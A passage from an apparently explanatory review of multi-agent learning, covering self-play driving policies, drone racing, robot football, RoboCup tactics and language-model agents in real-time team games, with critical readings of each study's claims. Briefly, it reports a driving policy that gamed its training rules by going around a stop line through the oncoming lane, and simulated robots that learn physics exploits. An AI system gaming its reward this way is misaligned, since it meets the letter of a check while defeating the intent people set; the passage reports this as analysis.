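| CARLA | Hand-designed situations on routes of 1–3 km | Follow fixed rules and can change lanes | Driving scores of 92–99 out of 100 on three sets of routes |
| nuPlan | Short scenes based on recordings from four cities | Follow the middle of the lane and slow down for traffic ahead | 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes |
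| Waymax | Short scenes based on recordings from several US cities | Follow recorded drivers' paths and slow down for traffic ahead | 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes |

The policy outperformed the best earlier systems on all three benchmarks, although most of those systems were designed or trained for just one. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined every collision in nuPlan and Waymax, the two benchmarks based on recordings. They judged the policy to be at fault for none of the collisions in nuPlan and only five in Waymax. Many of the others happened because two road users already overlapped when the scene began.

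This is a stronger result than success in new kitchens from the same generator, because the roads came from real cities, the other vehicles ran on different software, and each benchmark had its own rules. For example, CARLA penalises running a red light almost as heavily as hitting a car, while nuPlan does not penalise it. But the task was still to drive to a destination among other road users.

The results also show less about driving among humans than the paper's abstract may suggest when it says the policy drove "amidst human drivers". In nuPlan and Waymax, the scenes began with recorded traffic, but a formula then controlled when the other vehicles accelerated and braked.

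In Gigaflow itself, the policy drove more than three million km on average between incidents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note for reference that human drivers in the United States average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. But every road user in the simulation was a copy of the same policy, set to drive safely, so the Gigaflow figure can't show whether the policy relies on conventions that work only between copies.

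### Driving conventions that people do not share

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) looked for such conventions. They trained a policy by self-play with a much simpler reward, +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. They tested it on 10,000 new scenes from the same collection of recordings that supplied the training roads. When the other road users were copies of the policy, it collided in 1.0% of drives. When they followed their recorded human paths, it collided in 2.7% and was at fault in 2.1%.

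A small amount of human driving reduced the problem. Cornelisse and colleagues trained a second network, τ, to imitate recorded drivers, and made the policy maximise

J(π) − λ E[ D(τ, π) ],

where J is the usual objective and D measures how far the policy's choices depart from the imitator's. DeepMind used the same kind of penalty to keep its humanoid footballers close to their drills. With 30 minutes of recordings, at-fault collisions fell to 0.7%, and with three hours to 0.6%. The new policy kept a greater distance and gave way more often.

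It also left the road more often, in 1.4% of drives compared with 0.6% with 30 minutes of recordings, so the share of drives completed safely hardly changed. Recorded drivers cannot react, so the test can show whether a policy fits in with what people did, but not how people would respond to it.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes a system similar to Gigaflow, trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia. In CARLA it did far worse than Gigaflow, with driving scores between 17 and 30 on the same three sets of routes. In Waymax, the better of the paper's two policies scored 96.4, close to Gigaflow's 99.2. A policy that does well in short scenes like Waymax's can therefore still fail on longer drives like CARLA's.

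This repetition used networks about a tenth of the size of Gigaflow's, with between 57 and 630 years of driving experience instead of 9,500. So the low scores don't show that Gigaflow's results were wrong, but the individual failures help to explain what can go wrong in an unfamiliar environment.

Many of the failures came from differences between the training rules and CARLA's. In training, the policy lost reward only if it touched a stop line while the light was red. CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but has not fully entered the junction when the light changes. Sisask and colleagues estimate that this difference caused 84% of the red-light violations they inspected. In the other 16%, the policy exploited a gap in its training rules. The stop line covered only the lane leading into the junction, so the car drove around it through the oncoming lane.

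Other failures came from unfamiliar roads and drivers. The policy sometimes stopped halfway through a tight turn, probably because it had not trained on CARLA's maps. It also moved out to overtake when another car was coming. Both cars braked, and then neither moved out of the way.

The clearest example of a private convention comes from 63 staged encounters in Tartu. Two cars, each driven by a copy of the policy, approached each other, one on a main road and the other on a side road with a stop line. They never collided, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way. When the researchers hid the stop lines, the outcome changed in only one encounter.

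The copies had evidently learned another way to decide who goes first, which took almost no account of the stop lines. It worked perfectly between copies, but with a person driving on the main road, it would often work only if that person braked for a car that should have waited. The policy had no reward for giving way at these lines, and Sisask and colleagues say they have not yet found a general way to define such a reward.

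These policies also received the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly, rather than inferring them from camera images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to train from simulated images. *SHRED* (2026) points out another simplification in Gigaflow, where even pedestrians moved according to the same equations as vehicles. It gives each kind of road user its own way of moving. Sisask and colleagues hope eventually to use a self-play policy in a real car in Tartu, but they think their collision rates are still too high.

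## Trials on physical robots

All the agents described so far acted in software. A physical robot's sensors are noisy, so its estimates of its own position and the ball's are always slightly wrong. Its commands also take effect late. A racing drone flying at 22 m/s covers 88 cm during a 40-millisecond delay. Collisions cause damage, so a robot can't learn by crashing thousands of times. Simulators also leave out some real-world physics and get some of it wrong.

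Researchers usually train a policy in simulation and then copy it to the robot. Faults in the simulator can then carry over into the robot's behaviour. *Team Description for RoboCup 2026* (Röfer, Laue and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simulator in which the team's football robots learned to move did not handle floor friction correctly. The team also had to work around its handling of collisions between the ball and the soles of the robots' feet. A robot could learn a kick that works only in the simulator, much as OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents learned to surf on boxes.

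The usual remedy, domain randomisation, varies the simulator's properties during training so that the policy can't depend on any exact value. *Playing Soccer Like Humans Do* (2026) identifies two main differences between simulated and real robot football: the contact between robot and ball, and errors in estimating where things are. Its training program therefore varies friction, bounciness, the ball's mass and the delay in the motors. It also adds errors to the robot's observations and occasionally pushes the robot.

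Randomisation gets harder with several robots because the differences between them matter too. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots* that too much randomisation can also make a policy too cautious to perform its task.

### Drone racing in Zurich

In the fastest of these trials, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) raced up to four drones at once at the University of Zurich (*Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*). Each drone weighs 220 grams. The track is about 75 metres long and has seven gates, each 1.5 metres square. A race lasts three laps, or 21 gates, and a drone that crashes is normally out. The main measure is race completion, the share of the race that a drone finishes before crashing.

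Drones that fly close together disturb one another with the air from their propellers, called downwash. Geles and colleagues added a rough model of it to their simulator. The air leaves the propellers at a speed of

v = √(T / 2ρA),

where T is the thrust, ρ the density of the air and A the area the propellers sweep. For these drones that is about 7 m/s when hovering and 18 m/s at full thrust. To check that the model was useful, the researchers had one drone circle half a metre below another. Drones that had trained without downwash changed height or fell behind when they followed the upper drone. Those that had trained with it sped up to get out of the disturbed air and kept their height.

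The simulator also varied each drone's mass by up to 5% and its thrust and drag by up to 10%, delayed commands by up to 40 milliseconds, and added noise to the measurements.

At each step, a drone's reward was

r = progress − turning − proximity + rank.

Progress is how many metres closer the drone has come to the next gate. The next two terms penalise fast rotation and flying within 20 cm of another drone, and the last rewards being ahead. A drone makes 50 decisions a second, so at 20 m/s its progress reward is about 0.4 per step. Being first instead of last among four drones adds only 0.0075. The drones therefore learned mainly to fly fast without crashing and had only a slight incentive to beat the others.

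Geles and colleagues write that their drones learned to fly safely "without explicit safety constraints". Training imposed no hard limits, but it did penalise close approaches and every kind of collision.

### Four ways to train a racer

The study compared four main training schemes:

| Scheme | Opponents in training | Average lap in mixed races | Result in races between four copies |
|---|---|---|---|
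| Single-agent | None | 4.93 s | 85% chance of a collision at the first gate |
| Independent learning | Three other drones, each learning with its own network | 5.02 s | About 60% completion |
| Self-play | Past versions of itself | 5.06 s | About 90% completion |
| League | Past versions of itself and a fixed pool of other policies | 4.96 s | About 90% completion |

In the league, three-quarters of the opponents were past versions of the learner, with recent versions chosen more often. The rest came from a fixed pool of 20 policies, four from single-agent training and sixteen from various stages of independent learning. AlphaStar's league, by contrast, kept training new exploiters to attack its main agents.

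For the mixed races, Geles and colleagues took four policies from each scheme, plus four from a version of the league without the network component that handles a varying number of opponents. They drew 1,000 line-ups of four policies and simulated 64 races with each.

Single-agent policies flew the fastest laps but failed to finish most of their races. Self-play policies completed about 80% of the course. League policies completed the largest share, and their laps were only 0.03 seconds slower than the single-agent policies'. Most crashes were collisions with other drones, except in the league version without the special component, which hit gates more often.

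The single-agent policies nevertheless won the most races. Geles and colleagues acknowledge that the reckless policy may be the better choice if only first place counts. The test somewhat favoured the league policies because they had trained against single-agent and independent learners, and the self-play policies had not trained against either.

Independent learners from the same training run avoided one another almost perfectly, because each drone had learned its own racing line and the lines were compatible. When Geles and colleagues raced each policy against copies of itself, all four drones tried to fly the same line, and completion fell to about 60%. Private conventions also caused trouble in Overcooked, but there it arose between agents that had not trained together.

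League-trained policies performed better than the alternatives as the track got more crowded. With eight drones, twice the number in training, they outperformed self-play policies and completed 56% of the course on average, or about 12 of the 21 gates. Across races with one to eight copies of a policy, an average of 23% of league drones crashed, compared with 78% of single-agent drones.

### Real races and a champion pilot

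Geles and colleagues then flew the league policy on real drones without further training. Their human opponent was Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss drone racing champion.

| Race | Number of races | Drones' average completion | Pilot's average completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two drones | 3 | 100% | – |
| Three drones | 3 | 100% | – |
| Four drones | 3 | 90.87% | – |
| One drone against the pilot | 5 | 100% | 53.33% |
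| Three drones against the pilot | 4 | 91.67% | 58.33% |

The completion rate with four real drones was close to the 90% achieved in simulation. This is good evidence that the policy transferred to hardware, though it comes from only three races.

The comparison with Schaepper is harder to interpret. In the four races against three drones, his 58.33% amounts to 49 of 84 gates. He never collided with a drone in those races, though there was one contact in the races against a single drone. He was usually behind, took more and more risks to catch up, and hit gates or lost control. He said that falling behind early forces a pilot to fly riskier lines. The races are therefore better evidence of how a person flies when chasing drones than of how well drones avoid a person, since he was seldom in their way.

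The start may have decided much of the outcome. When both were already at racing speed, Schaepper's best lap took 5.19 seconds and the policy's took 5.10. In solo trials from the starting line, however, his best first lap was 1.09 seconds slower than the policy's and his best three-lap time was 1.04 seconds slower, so he had lost the time by the end of the first lap. The policy's drones started from a hover, while Schaepper preferred to take off from a podium. The drones waited a random 50 to 250 milliseconds after the signal to imitate human reactions.

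Geles and colleagues call the racing superhuman based on nine races against one pilot, Schaepper, on one track. The drones also had better information than Schaepper, who saw only the view from his own drone's camera. 42 cameras around the arena measured the drones' positions, and the system gave each drone the position and speed of every competitor. Outside such an arena, the drones would have to find one another with their own sensors.

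The drones were also rivals. Like the simulated drivers, they had to coordinate to avoid collisions, but no drone gained anything by helping another.

### Football with four-legged robots

In *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams*, Su, Gao and colleagues (2025) studied how robots can help a teammate. Two four-legged robots attacked a goal that a third defended, on a field of 10 by 8 metres. Without external cameras, each robot found the ball with its own laser scanner, worked out its own position, and broadcast that position to the others.

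The robots learned in two layers, much like DeepMind's simulated humanoid footballers. They first learned walking, dribbling and kicking separately. A team policy then learned to choose, five times a second, either a skill and one of eight directions or to stop. This arrangement won 98.3% of simulated games against an opponent that stood still, compared with 37.5% for a single policy that controlled the joints directly.

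Attackers and defenders trained in turn. While one side learned, the other stayed fixed, and the learning side met all its opponent's saved versions. When its score, counted as

share of wins + ½ × share of draws,

passed a threshold, the sides swapped. The attackers learned to vary their play, passing against some defenders and running alone against others. In one simulated game from late in training, an attacker blocked the defender's path, received a pass from its partner and scored.

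Su and colleagues stress that no reward was specifically for cooperation. That is true of passing, although a forward pass earned the general reward for moving the ball towards the opposing goal. The rewards did more to encourage a division of roles, with one robot going for the ball while the other kept its distance. A robot was rewarded for approaching the ball only if it was the closest on its team, and it was penalised for getting too close to any other robot.

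Some behaviour also followed hand-written rules. One rule made a robot walk to the ball if it chose to dribble when the ball was too far away, and another stopped robots from walking into one another.

The evidence from real robots is a few games. In one, the first attacker passed to the second, which scored. The defender in that game followed a hand-written rule and always walked towards the ball, so it was easy to draw away from the receiver. In another, a trained defender intercepted the ball and counterattacked. In a third, a person replaced the second attacker, received a pass and scored. One goal is not enough to tell whether the robot adapted to the person or the person went where the ball was going.

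Su and colleagues also mapped the attackers' value function. Its estimates were higher when the first attacker tried to pass and when the second moved closer to receive the ball. This is consistent with deliberate passing, but the policy doesn't use the value function to choose where to kick. The study doesn't report the number of passes, how often they reached a teammate, or how well an attacker played with a partner from another training run.

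The policy was sensitive even to small changes. In simulation, the attackers beat the ball-chasing defender in 89.2% of games from the usual starting positions. They won 81.9% when the defender started from a wider area and 68.9% when the attackers started from a wider area.

### Robots that fall out of step

In the Zurich and quadruped studies, the simulator mainly had to model each robot's physics accurately. Zhao and colleagues, at the Chinese company Tencent, had a problem that arises only when several robots work together. Their robots are small cars that can slide under hollow blocks to lift and carry them, and can unfold ramps to reach a second floor.

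In the simulator used for training, every robot finishes its action at the same moment. A physical robot takes about a second to move one block's length from a standstill and less if it is already moving, and turning takes extra time, so the robots are out of step after a few actions. If one robot must place a ramp just before another drives up it, the second may arrive too early and face a situation that never occurred in training.

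Zhao and colleagues had a second, more realistic simulator in which robots do fall out of step, but it was too slow for training. They used it to collect unfamiliar situations instead:

1. Train the team in the fast simulator.
2. Let it play several games in the realistic one.
3. Pick three of these games and save the situation at five points in each.
4. Train the team again in the fast simulator, starting from the saved situations.

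This method is called out-of-distribution state initialisation (OODSI). The robots still move in sync during the second round of training, so they don't experience delays, but they learn to continue from the disordered states that delays cause.

The study compared OODSI with domain randomisation, which here meant replacing 30% of the robots' actions with "stop". In the building task, a team had to arrange blocks into letters. In the contest, two teams each tried to build a two-storey structure, but there was only enough material for one structure.

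| Training | Building task, fast simulator | Building task, realistic simulator | Contest, realistic simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97% | 47% | 43% |
| With randomisation | 90% | 50% | 47% |
| With OODSI | 98% | 67% | 53% |
| With both | 99% | 77% | 67% |

The fall from 97% to 47% shows how much a team can lose when only the timing changes. OODSI recovered a good part of the loss, and the combination recovered more. But each figure for the realistic simulator comes from 30 games, so the difference between 47% and 50% is one game. The contest's success rate counts wins by both teams, so it measures how often either team finished building, not how well each competed.

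The paper describes these results as transfer from simulation to reality, although both environments are simulators. For the real robots, it gives only examples and no success rate. A robot drove into the other team's territory and held up a block to obstruct its opponents, as robots had done in both simulators.

### Eleven against eleven at RoboCup

In 1997, the founders of RoboCup, an international robotics competition, set the goal of beating the human football world champions with robots by 2050. At RoboCup 2026 in Incheon, South Korea, two teams of eleven humanoid robots played each other for the first time. B-Human, a team from the University of Bremen and the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, beat HTWK Robots from Leipzig 4–0 in a match that lasted one half.

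B-Human also won all eight of its regular games, with three or five players a side, according to the University of Bremen's *Germany’s Human Soccer Team Is Out, Bremen’s Robots Are World Champions* (2026). In August it won the five-a-side title at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing.

Ubbo Visser, the president of the RoboCup Federation, credited the new robots and a "new level of intelligence provided by AI", as Smith (2026) reports in *First 11 vs 11 humanoid soccer game played at RoboCup 2026*. A reader could easily conclude that the robots had learned to play as a team. B-Human's own account, *B-Human '26* by Hasselbring, Laue and colleagues (2026), shows that they had not:

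| Task | How B-Human's robots do it |
|---|---|
| Walking, kicking, standing up | Learned by reinforcement learning in simulation |
| Recognising the ball and other robots | Learned from labelled images |
| Choosing a tactic | Hand-written tactics and conditions, and a vote among the players |
| Deciding who takes which position | An optimisation method |
| Deciding who goes for the ball | A hand-written estimate of who can get there first |
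| Finding a good place to stand | Hand-written ratings of places on the field |
| Choosing whom to pass to | Hand-written estimates of success |

A tactic is a list of positions, such as one defender, one midfielder and two forwards. Each robot votes for a tactic based on where the ball has been and how many players are available. In a tie, the option backed by the player with the lower number wins.

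Each robot then works out which teammate should take which position so that the longest walk is as short as possible. Suppose one player stands at 0 metres and another at 4, and the positions are at 4 and 8 metres. Both players could move forward 4 metres, or the first could walk 8 while the second stays put. The total distance is the same, but the robots choose to walk 4 metres each because both positions are filled sooner.

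Ten outfield players can be assigned to ten positions in 3,628,800 ways. Checking them all took about 150 milliseconds on a desktop computer, but B-Human's robots make this decision 60 times a second. Hasselbring and colleagues therefore sort the distances between robots and positions from shortest to longest and replace them with the weights 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each weight is greater than the sum of all the smaller ones, so the assignment with the lowest total keeps the longest walk as short as possible, then the second longest, and so on. A standard algorithm can find that assignment about 7,000 times faster than checking them all.

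The robots must all reach the same answer without a central controller. Each robot therefore uses the positions that the players last sent one another, including its own, even though it has a newer estimate of where it is. The programmers specified this convention, so the robots don't have to discover one in training.

The robot with the ball compares its options by multiplying two estimates:

value of a pass = chance that it arrives × chance of scoring from there.

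If a pass has an 80% chance of arriving and the receiver has a 30% chance of scoring (invented figures), passing gives a 24% chance of scoring. The robot therefore chooses the pass over a direct shot with a 20% chance. Its teammates look for places that make such passes possible. A robot that chases the ball keeps its position in the tactic, so no teammate moves to fill it, which spreads the players out.

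### Why the tactics were not learned

Hasselbring and colleagues had clear practical reasons for writing their team tactics by hand, though they do not argue against learning them. They already had tactical software from years of competition with smaller robots, and like many other teams they had less than six months with the new ones. The software also had to work with anything from one to eleven players, on fields of several sizes, and when a penalty took a robot off the pitch. Hand-written tactics can cover these cases with a few extra rules, whereas a learned policy would need training or at least testing in each. Su and colleagues name the growing amount of training as one obstacle to larger learned teams.

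*Reinforcement Learning Within the Classical Robotics Stack* (2024), by another RoboCup team, argues that training one policy to do everything is often intractable in a setting this complex. The team's robots therefore learned separate behaviours, and hand-written rules chose between them. The team won its division in 2024.

Movement is easier to learn separately, because a robot can practise walking and kicking without teammates or opponents. The new robots also offered most in this area. In Xinhua's *German humanoid robot soccer team praises development of robots in China* (2026), Thomas Röfer, one of B-Human's leaders, credited deep learning with fast, steady walking and easier recognition of the surroundings. B-Human's *Software Survey 2026* (2026) states that the robots still use fixed poses when they fall or when someone handles them, to keep people safe.

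It is unclear how much teamwork contributed to B-Human's victories. All the teams in its division used the same type of robot, and all used learned movements, but many relied on the manufacturer's. The University of Bremen says that B-Human's own walking, kicking and standing up gave it a decisive advantage. Hasselbring and colleagues credit both the existing team software and the new movements, which made that software effective. Testing another team with B-Human's movements, or B-Human with another team's tactics, would help to separate the effects of movement and teamwork.

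Teams may eventually use learned tactics in the competition. The *Team Description Paper Hamburg Bit-Bots 2026* (2026) says that the Hamburg team has begun researching team behaviour learned in simulation and is still working on learned walking, kicking, dribbling and getting up.

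## Language-model agents in real-time team tasks

A language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text, can play a game it has never practised. Researchers describe the rules and the current situation in words, sometimes add a picture of the screen, and ask for the next action. The model already has general knowledge from its training text, for example that walls stop bullets and that two people shouldn't do the same job. The agents that beat people at Capture the Flag and Dota 2 had to learn such things by playing an enormous number of games.

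The drawback is that language-model agents are slow. In a recent shooting game, Google's Gemini-3.1 Pro typically took 3.2 seconds to make one decision. One of DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents could make 48 decisions in that time.

A team of language models can fail because its members don't know how to work together, or because they know how but act too late. Researchers can separate these causes by running the same game with and without pauses.

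### Slow and fast models against the clock

In *The World Won't Wait*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with six kinds of single-player game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris. GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model from OpenAI, took about 19 seconds to reply. Jev, a small "decision model" that only chooses from a list of options, took half a second. When the games paused for each reply, GPT-6.1-sol did better than Jev in five of the six. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.5 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.5.

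Fast replies alone were not enough for a high score either, since several models that replied faster than Jev scored lower. The best of the 13 models averaged only 16.6.

Pan and colleagues then used the slow model to teach the fast one. Between games, GPT-6.1-sol studied Jev's failures, tried alternatives in paused or slowed copies of the game, and wrote short instructions, for example to release the jump button before jumping again. After two rounds, Jev averaged 24.2 without help during play. The method needs a game that researchers can stop and restart from a saved position.

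### A team shooting game with and without pauses

*ROAR* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) extended the comparison to teams. In the cooperative level of its game, four agents under fire from gun turrets have five minutes to collect coins scattered around an arena. The score is mainly the share of coins collected. The game also has a single-player version, a free-for-all, and a level with two teams of two.

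Each character had its own copy of the model, which received the screen image and a text description of the game. The copies could not send messages, and their "thinking" mode was off.

In the paused version, the game waits for every agent before each step. In the real-time versions, it advances one step every 250 or 40 milliseconds. An action lasts for one step, and a character whose model hasn't replied stands still. At its typical speed, Gemini-3.1 Pro could act on about one step in 13 at 250 milliseconds and one in 81 at 40 milliseconds.

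| Model | Median reply time | Cooperative, paused | Cooperative, 250 ms | Cooperative, 40 ms | Single-player, paused | Single-player, 40 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.46 s | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Gemini-3.1 Pro | 3.24 s | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.86 s | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Qwen-3.5 9B | 0.10 s | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
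| Gemma-4 E4B | 0.06 s | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Wang and colleagues report that the cooperative level suffered the largest drop, which they attribute to the need to coordinate with teammates while the game continues. The drop was the largest in proportion, with Gemini-3.1 Pro losing 95% of its cooperative score and 83% of its single-player score. In points, however, it lost slightly more when playing alone (0.77 against 0.74), so most of the loss occurs even without a teammate. The single-player arena also has only a quarter of the cooperative arena's area, so teammates are not the only difference between the levels.

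Scores fell less in the levels with opponents, because the opponents were slow too. The two smallest models gained slightly in these levels as the stronger models lost their advantage.

Another experiment in the study counts against the idea that delay is especially harmful to cooperation. The researchers ran two other cooperative four-agent games on the same clocks. Gemini-3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 70% to 5% in ROAR, but only from 45% to 40% in a building game, and it stayed at 55% in a cooking game. Slow replies seem to matter most when the situation changes quickly, as it does under fire.

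The best evidence that delay itself causes the failures comes from a test with Qwen-3.5 27B, which normally replied in about 0.2 seconds. Wang and colleagues delayed its replies, changing nothing else about the model, in a game that advanced every 250 milliseconds. Its cooperative score fell from 0.18 with no added delay to 0.15 with a quarter of a second, 0.09 with one second and 0.02 with three seconds.

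But the delay made the model act on older information and also act less often, on 8% of steps instead of 74%. Researchers could separate these effects by letting a character continue its last action until the next one arrives, as in Pan and colleagues' games.

Better planning took longer, so it did not solve the problem. When a single copy of Gemini-3.1 Pro controlled all four characters, the team did better in the paused game, but each reply now took 4.9 seconds, and little or no advantage remained at 40 milliseconds. Giving each agent a memory and several rounds of reasoning had a similar effect. A simple scripted bot scored about 0.34 in the cooperative level at every speed, more than any language model scored in real time.

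### Coordination when the game waits

Pausing the game is not enough to make language models good teammates. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in ALEM, a survival game that waits for every agent to choose an action, so delay can't explain any failures there.

Three agents explore, gather materials, make tools and fight monsters on nine levels. Some tasks are synchronised, so two or three agents must act on the same target in the same step. Others are handovers, in which one agent starts a job and another must finish it within a window of at most 17 steps on the easiest setting and 6 on the hardest. The game randomly selects which trees, rocks or monsters need cooperation, and notifies the agents when they see one. The agents can message one another and keep private notes.

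The models were GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1 Pro, both with high reasoning settings, and 11 open-weight models from the Gemma-4, Llama-3 and Qwen-3.5 and 3.6 families. Each team consisted of three copies of one model. The table shows the percentage of the maximum reward on the hardest setting.

| Team | Ordinary achievements | Coordinated achievements | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1 Pro | 13.8 | 17.5 | 15.4 |
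| GPT-5.4 | 11.8 | 4.2 | 8.6 |
| Gemma-4 31B | 7.3 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| Average of all 13 models | 5.6 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| Agents trained for a billion steps | 13.6 | 17.6 | 15.3 |
| Three people | 24.4 | 18.9 | 22.1 |

The average score of about 6% is low partly because 100% would mean completing everything in a very large game. Three of the researchers reached only 22% in a two-hour session, though they used only 455 of the 10,000 steps and could have gone further. The average also covers 13 models, most of them much weaker than Gemini-3.1 Pro.

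Tessera and colleagues found several kinds of failure:

- Acting at the same moment. Where a task was impossible alone and needed simultaneous action, Gemini-3.1 Pro earned 18% of the possible reward and no other model more than 9%. Handovers were easier because they leave some slack.
- Building together. The agents have to collect materials, meet at a site and then build. Gemini-3.1 Pro earned 7% of this reward, the other models at most 2%, and the trained agents nothing.
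- Playing well individually but not together. GPT-5.4 was second only to Gemini-3.1 Pro in ordinary achievements, and its agents traded more than any others. But it did worse at coordinated tasks than some much smaller models.
- Working with a different model. In six mixed teams, coordinated achievements were on average 3.3 percentage points lower than the same models achieved in teams of their own kind. Ordinary achievements rose by 1.1 points.

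Without messages, Gemini-3.1 Pro's coordination score fell from 17.5% to 5.3%, while its score for ordinary achievements fell only from 13.8% to 11.6%. Its agents used messages mainly to propose targets, assign one another jobs and agree on timing, and rarely to ask questions. Their private notes sometimes listed actions for each coming turn, such as finishing a handover on turn 9 and giving a teammate wood on turn 11.

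Coordination also depended on reasoning, with Gemini-3.1 Pro scoring only 9.7% on coordination at the lowest reasoning setting. Reasoning helps agents coordinate but also delays their actions, which is a problem in real-time play.

### Copies that cannot communicate

Agents could avoid the delay of exchanging messages if each could predict what the others would do, which should be easiest for copies of the same model. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, August 2026) tested 13 models in games where all players chose once, at the same time. Each copy knew only the payoffs and that the other players were running the same model.

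In one example, two copies each choose A or B. If both choose A, the first copy gets 3 points and the second gets 2. If both choose B, the first gets 2 and the second gets 3. If they choose differently, neither gets anything. Both want to match, but the first prefers matching on A and the second prefers matching on B.

The study's baseline is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing alone. In the relevant equilibrium here, both players randomise between A and B. If the first player chooses A with probability p, the second expects 2p points from A and 3(1 − p) from B, which are equal when p = 3/5. By the same reasoning, the second player chooses A with probability 2/5. The two players match only 48% of the time, and each expects 1.2 points.

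If a is the players' combined payoff, N the combined payoff at this equilibrium and O the best possible, then a result above the equilibrium scores

(a − N) / (O − N).

Two copies that both choose A get a = 5, the best possible value, while N = 2.4, so their score is 1. If they fail to match, they get the worst possible score, −1.

Copies of the same model can match each other's choices without reasoning about each other, because they tend to choose the same thing. This tendency makes coordination harder when they have to choose differently, as when two defenders must take different attackers.

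The results for many of the smaller models fit this explanation. Gemma 3 12B, for example, scored well when copies had to make the same choice but below −0.5 when they had to make different ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did much better in games that required different choices, and Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best possible outcome in five of the seven types of game. Copies would find it easier to choose differently if something distinguished them, like the hero inputs in OpenAI Five.

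Sinishaw and colleagues also tested games between two teams of two or three agents. When agents had three actions to choose from, most models did worse than the equilibrium in nearly every type of game. For these games, the researchers used only the 11 open-weight models, none larger than 14 billion parameters, and left out Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna because of the cost, so we don't know whether stronger models would also do worse than the equilibrium. None of the games had a clock or a second round, whereas teammates in a real-time game can often correct a clash by watching each other.

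### Fast agents with a slow planner

Another way to deal with a language model's slowness is to call it less often. *SyncPlan* (You, Zhu and colleagues, August 2026) uses a language model to plan for the whole team. In one reply, the model gives every agent a chain of actions, such as moving to a place and then attacking. Fast low-level programs carry out the chains while the game continues.

The agents don't all finish their actions at the same time, so a chain can also include two kinds of wait command. One makes an agent wait until a teammate reaches a certain point in its own chain, and the other until something happens in the game, such as an enemy coming into view. An attacker can then hold back until its partner is in position, without another call to the language model.

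Wait commands can also leave a team stuck. If agent 1 is waiting for agent 2, and agent 2 is waiting for agent 1, neither will move. The program therefore keeps track of who is waiting for whom. If it finds agents waiting for each other in a circle, it requests a new plan from the coordinator.

A plan can also go out of date, for example when a cook drops a plate. A small, separate network compares the remaining plan with recent changes in the game and estimates the probability that the team needs a new plan. The coordinator replans only when this probability passes a threshold.

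The coordinator can be an off-the-shelf language model or a smaller one with special training. The special training starts with examples of good plans and continues with reinforcement learning, using the reward

R = progress + bonus for success − penalties.

The penalties are for plans that the program can't read or carry out, that end in a standstill, or that run out of time.

The first four tests used Overcooked. In three of them, the researchers disturbed the game by making a cook drop something, spilling part of a pot or moving a player. The table shows how often each team completed the task.

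| Kitchen | SyncPlan | Best other language-model method | Best agent trained in the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination, undisturbed | 96.1% | 91.3% | 92.0% |
| Coordination, disturbed | 93.0% | 71.5% | 88.7% |
| Ring, disturbed | 88.3% | 76.0% | 96.2% |
| Symmetric, disturbed | 100% | 96.3% | 98.1% |

SyncPlan took between 4 and 9 seconds to run in these tests, while the other language-model methods took from 13 minutes to 7 hours. The paper's abstract gives SyncPlan's running time as less than 0.05% of the others', but that is true only for the slowest methods, and SyncPlan took about 0.6% as long as the fastest one.

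Replanning at fixed, short intervals reduced the trained coordinator's success rate in the disturbed Coordination kitchen from 94% to 24%, because new plans kept interrupting half-finished ones.

In the second test, SyncPlan directed up to five heroes in Honor of Kings. Their task was to eliminate one particular enemy hero, a much smaller goal than winning a match. SyncPlan succeeded in 86.3% of attempts, compared with 68.7% for DPT-Agent, an earlier method, using Gemini-3.5-Flash.

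This gain of 17.6 percentage points mostly reflects the special training. With the same untrained Gemini-3.5-Flash as coordinator, SyncPlan succeeded in 72.1% of attempts, and the 3.4-point difference from DPT-Agent is within the margin of error. The method itself cut running time to about a third of DPT-Agent's, but with the untrained coordinator it was still about seven times too slow for real-time play. Only the specially trained coordinators were fast enough.

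### Training in one game or general knowledge

Training an agent in one game produces a policy that reacts in a fraction of a second but may be of little use in an unfamiliar environment. A language model can start on a new game as soon as someone explains the rules, although it has to work out what to do while the game is running.

ALEM offers the most direct comparison of language models and trained agents. On the hardest setting, Gemini-3.1 Pro, without any practice, coordinated as well as the best trained agents did after a billion training steps. On the easiest setting, the trained agents earned 21.4% of the total reward and Gemini-3.1 Pro earned 18.1%. The conditions favoured the language model, which had a written explanation of the rules and as much time as it needed. In ROAR, the same model collected hardly any coins when the game did not pause for it to respond.

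The two approaches can also be combined. Training on Honor of Kings made SyncPlan's coordinator fast enough for that game. In ROAR, Wang and colleagues trained the small Gemma-4 E4B with reinforcement learning for 30,000 steps in the single-player level. Its score at 250 milliseconds rose from zero to 0.14 and its replies took no longer, but they did not test whether it had become a better teammate.

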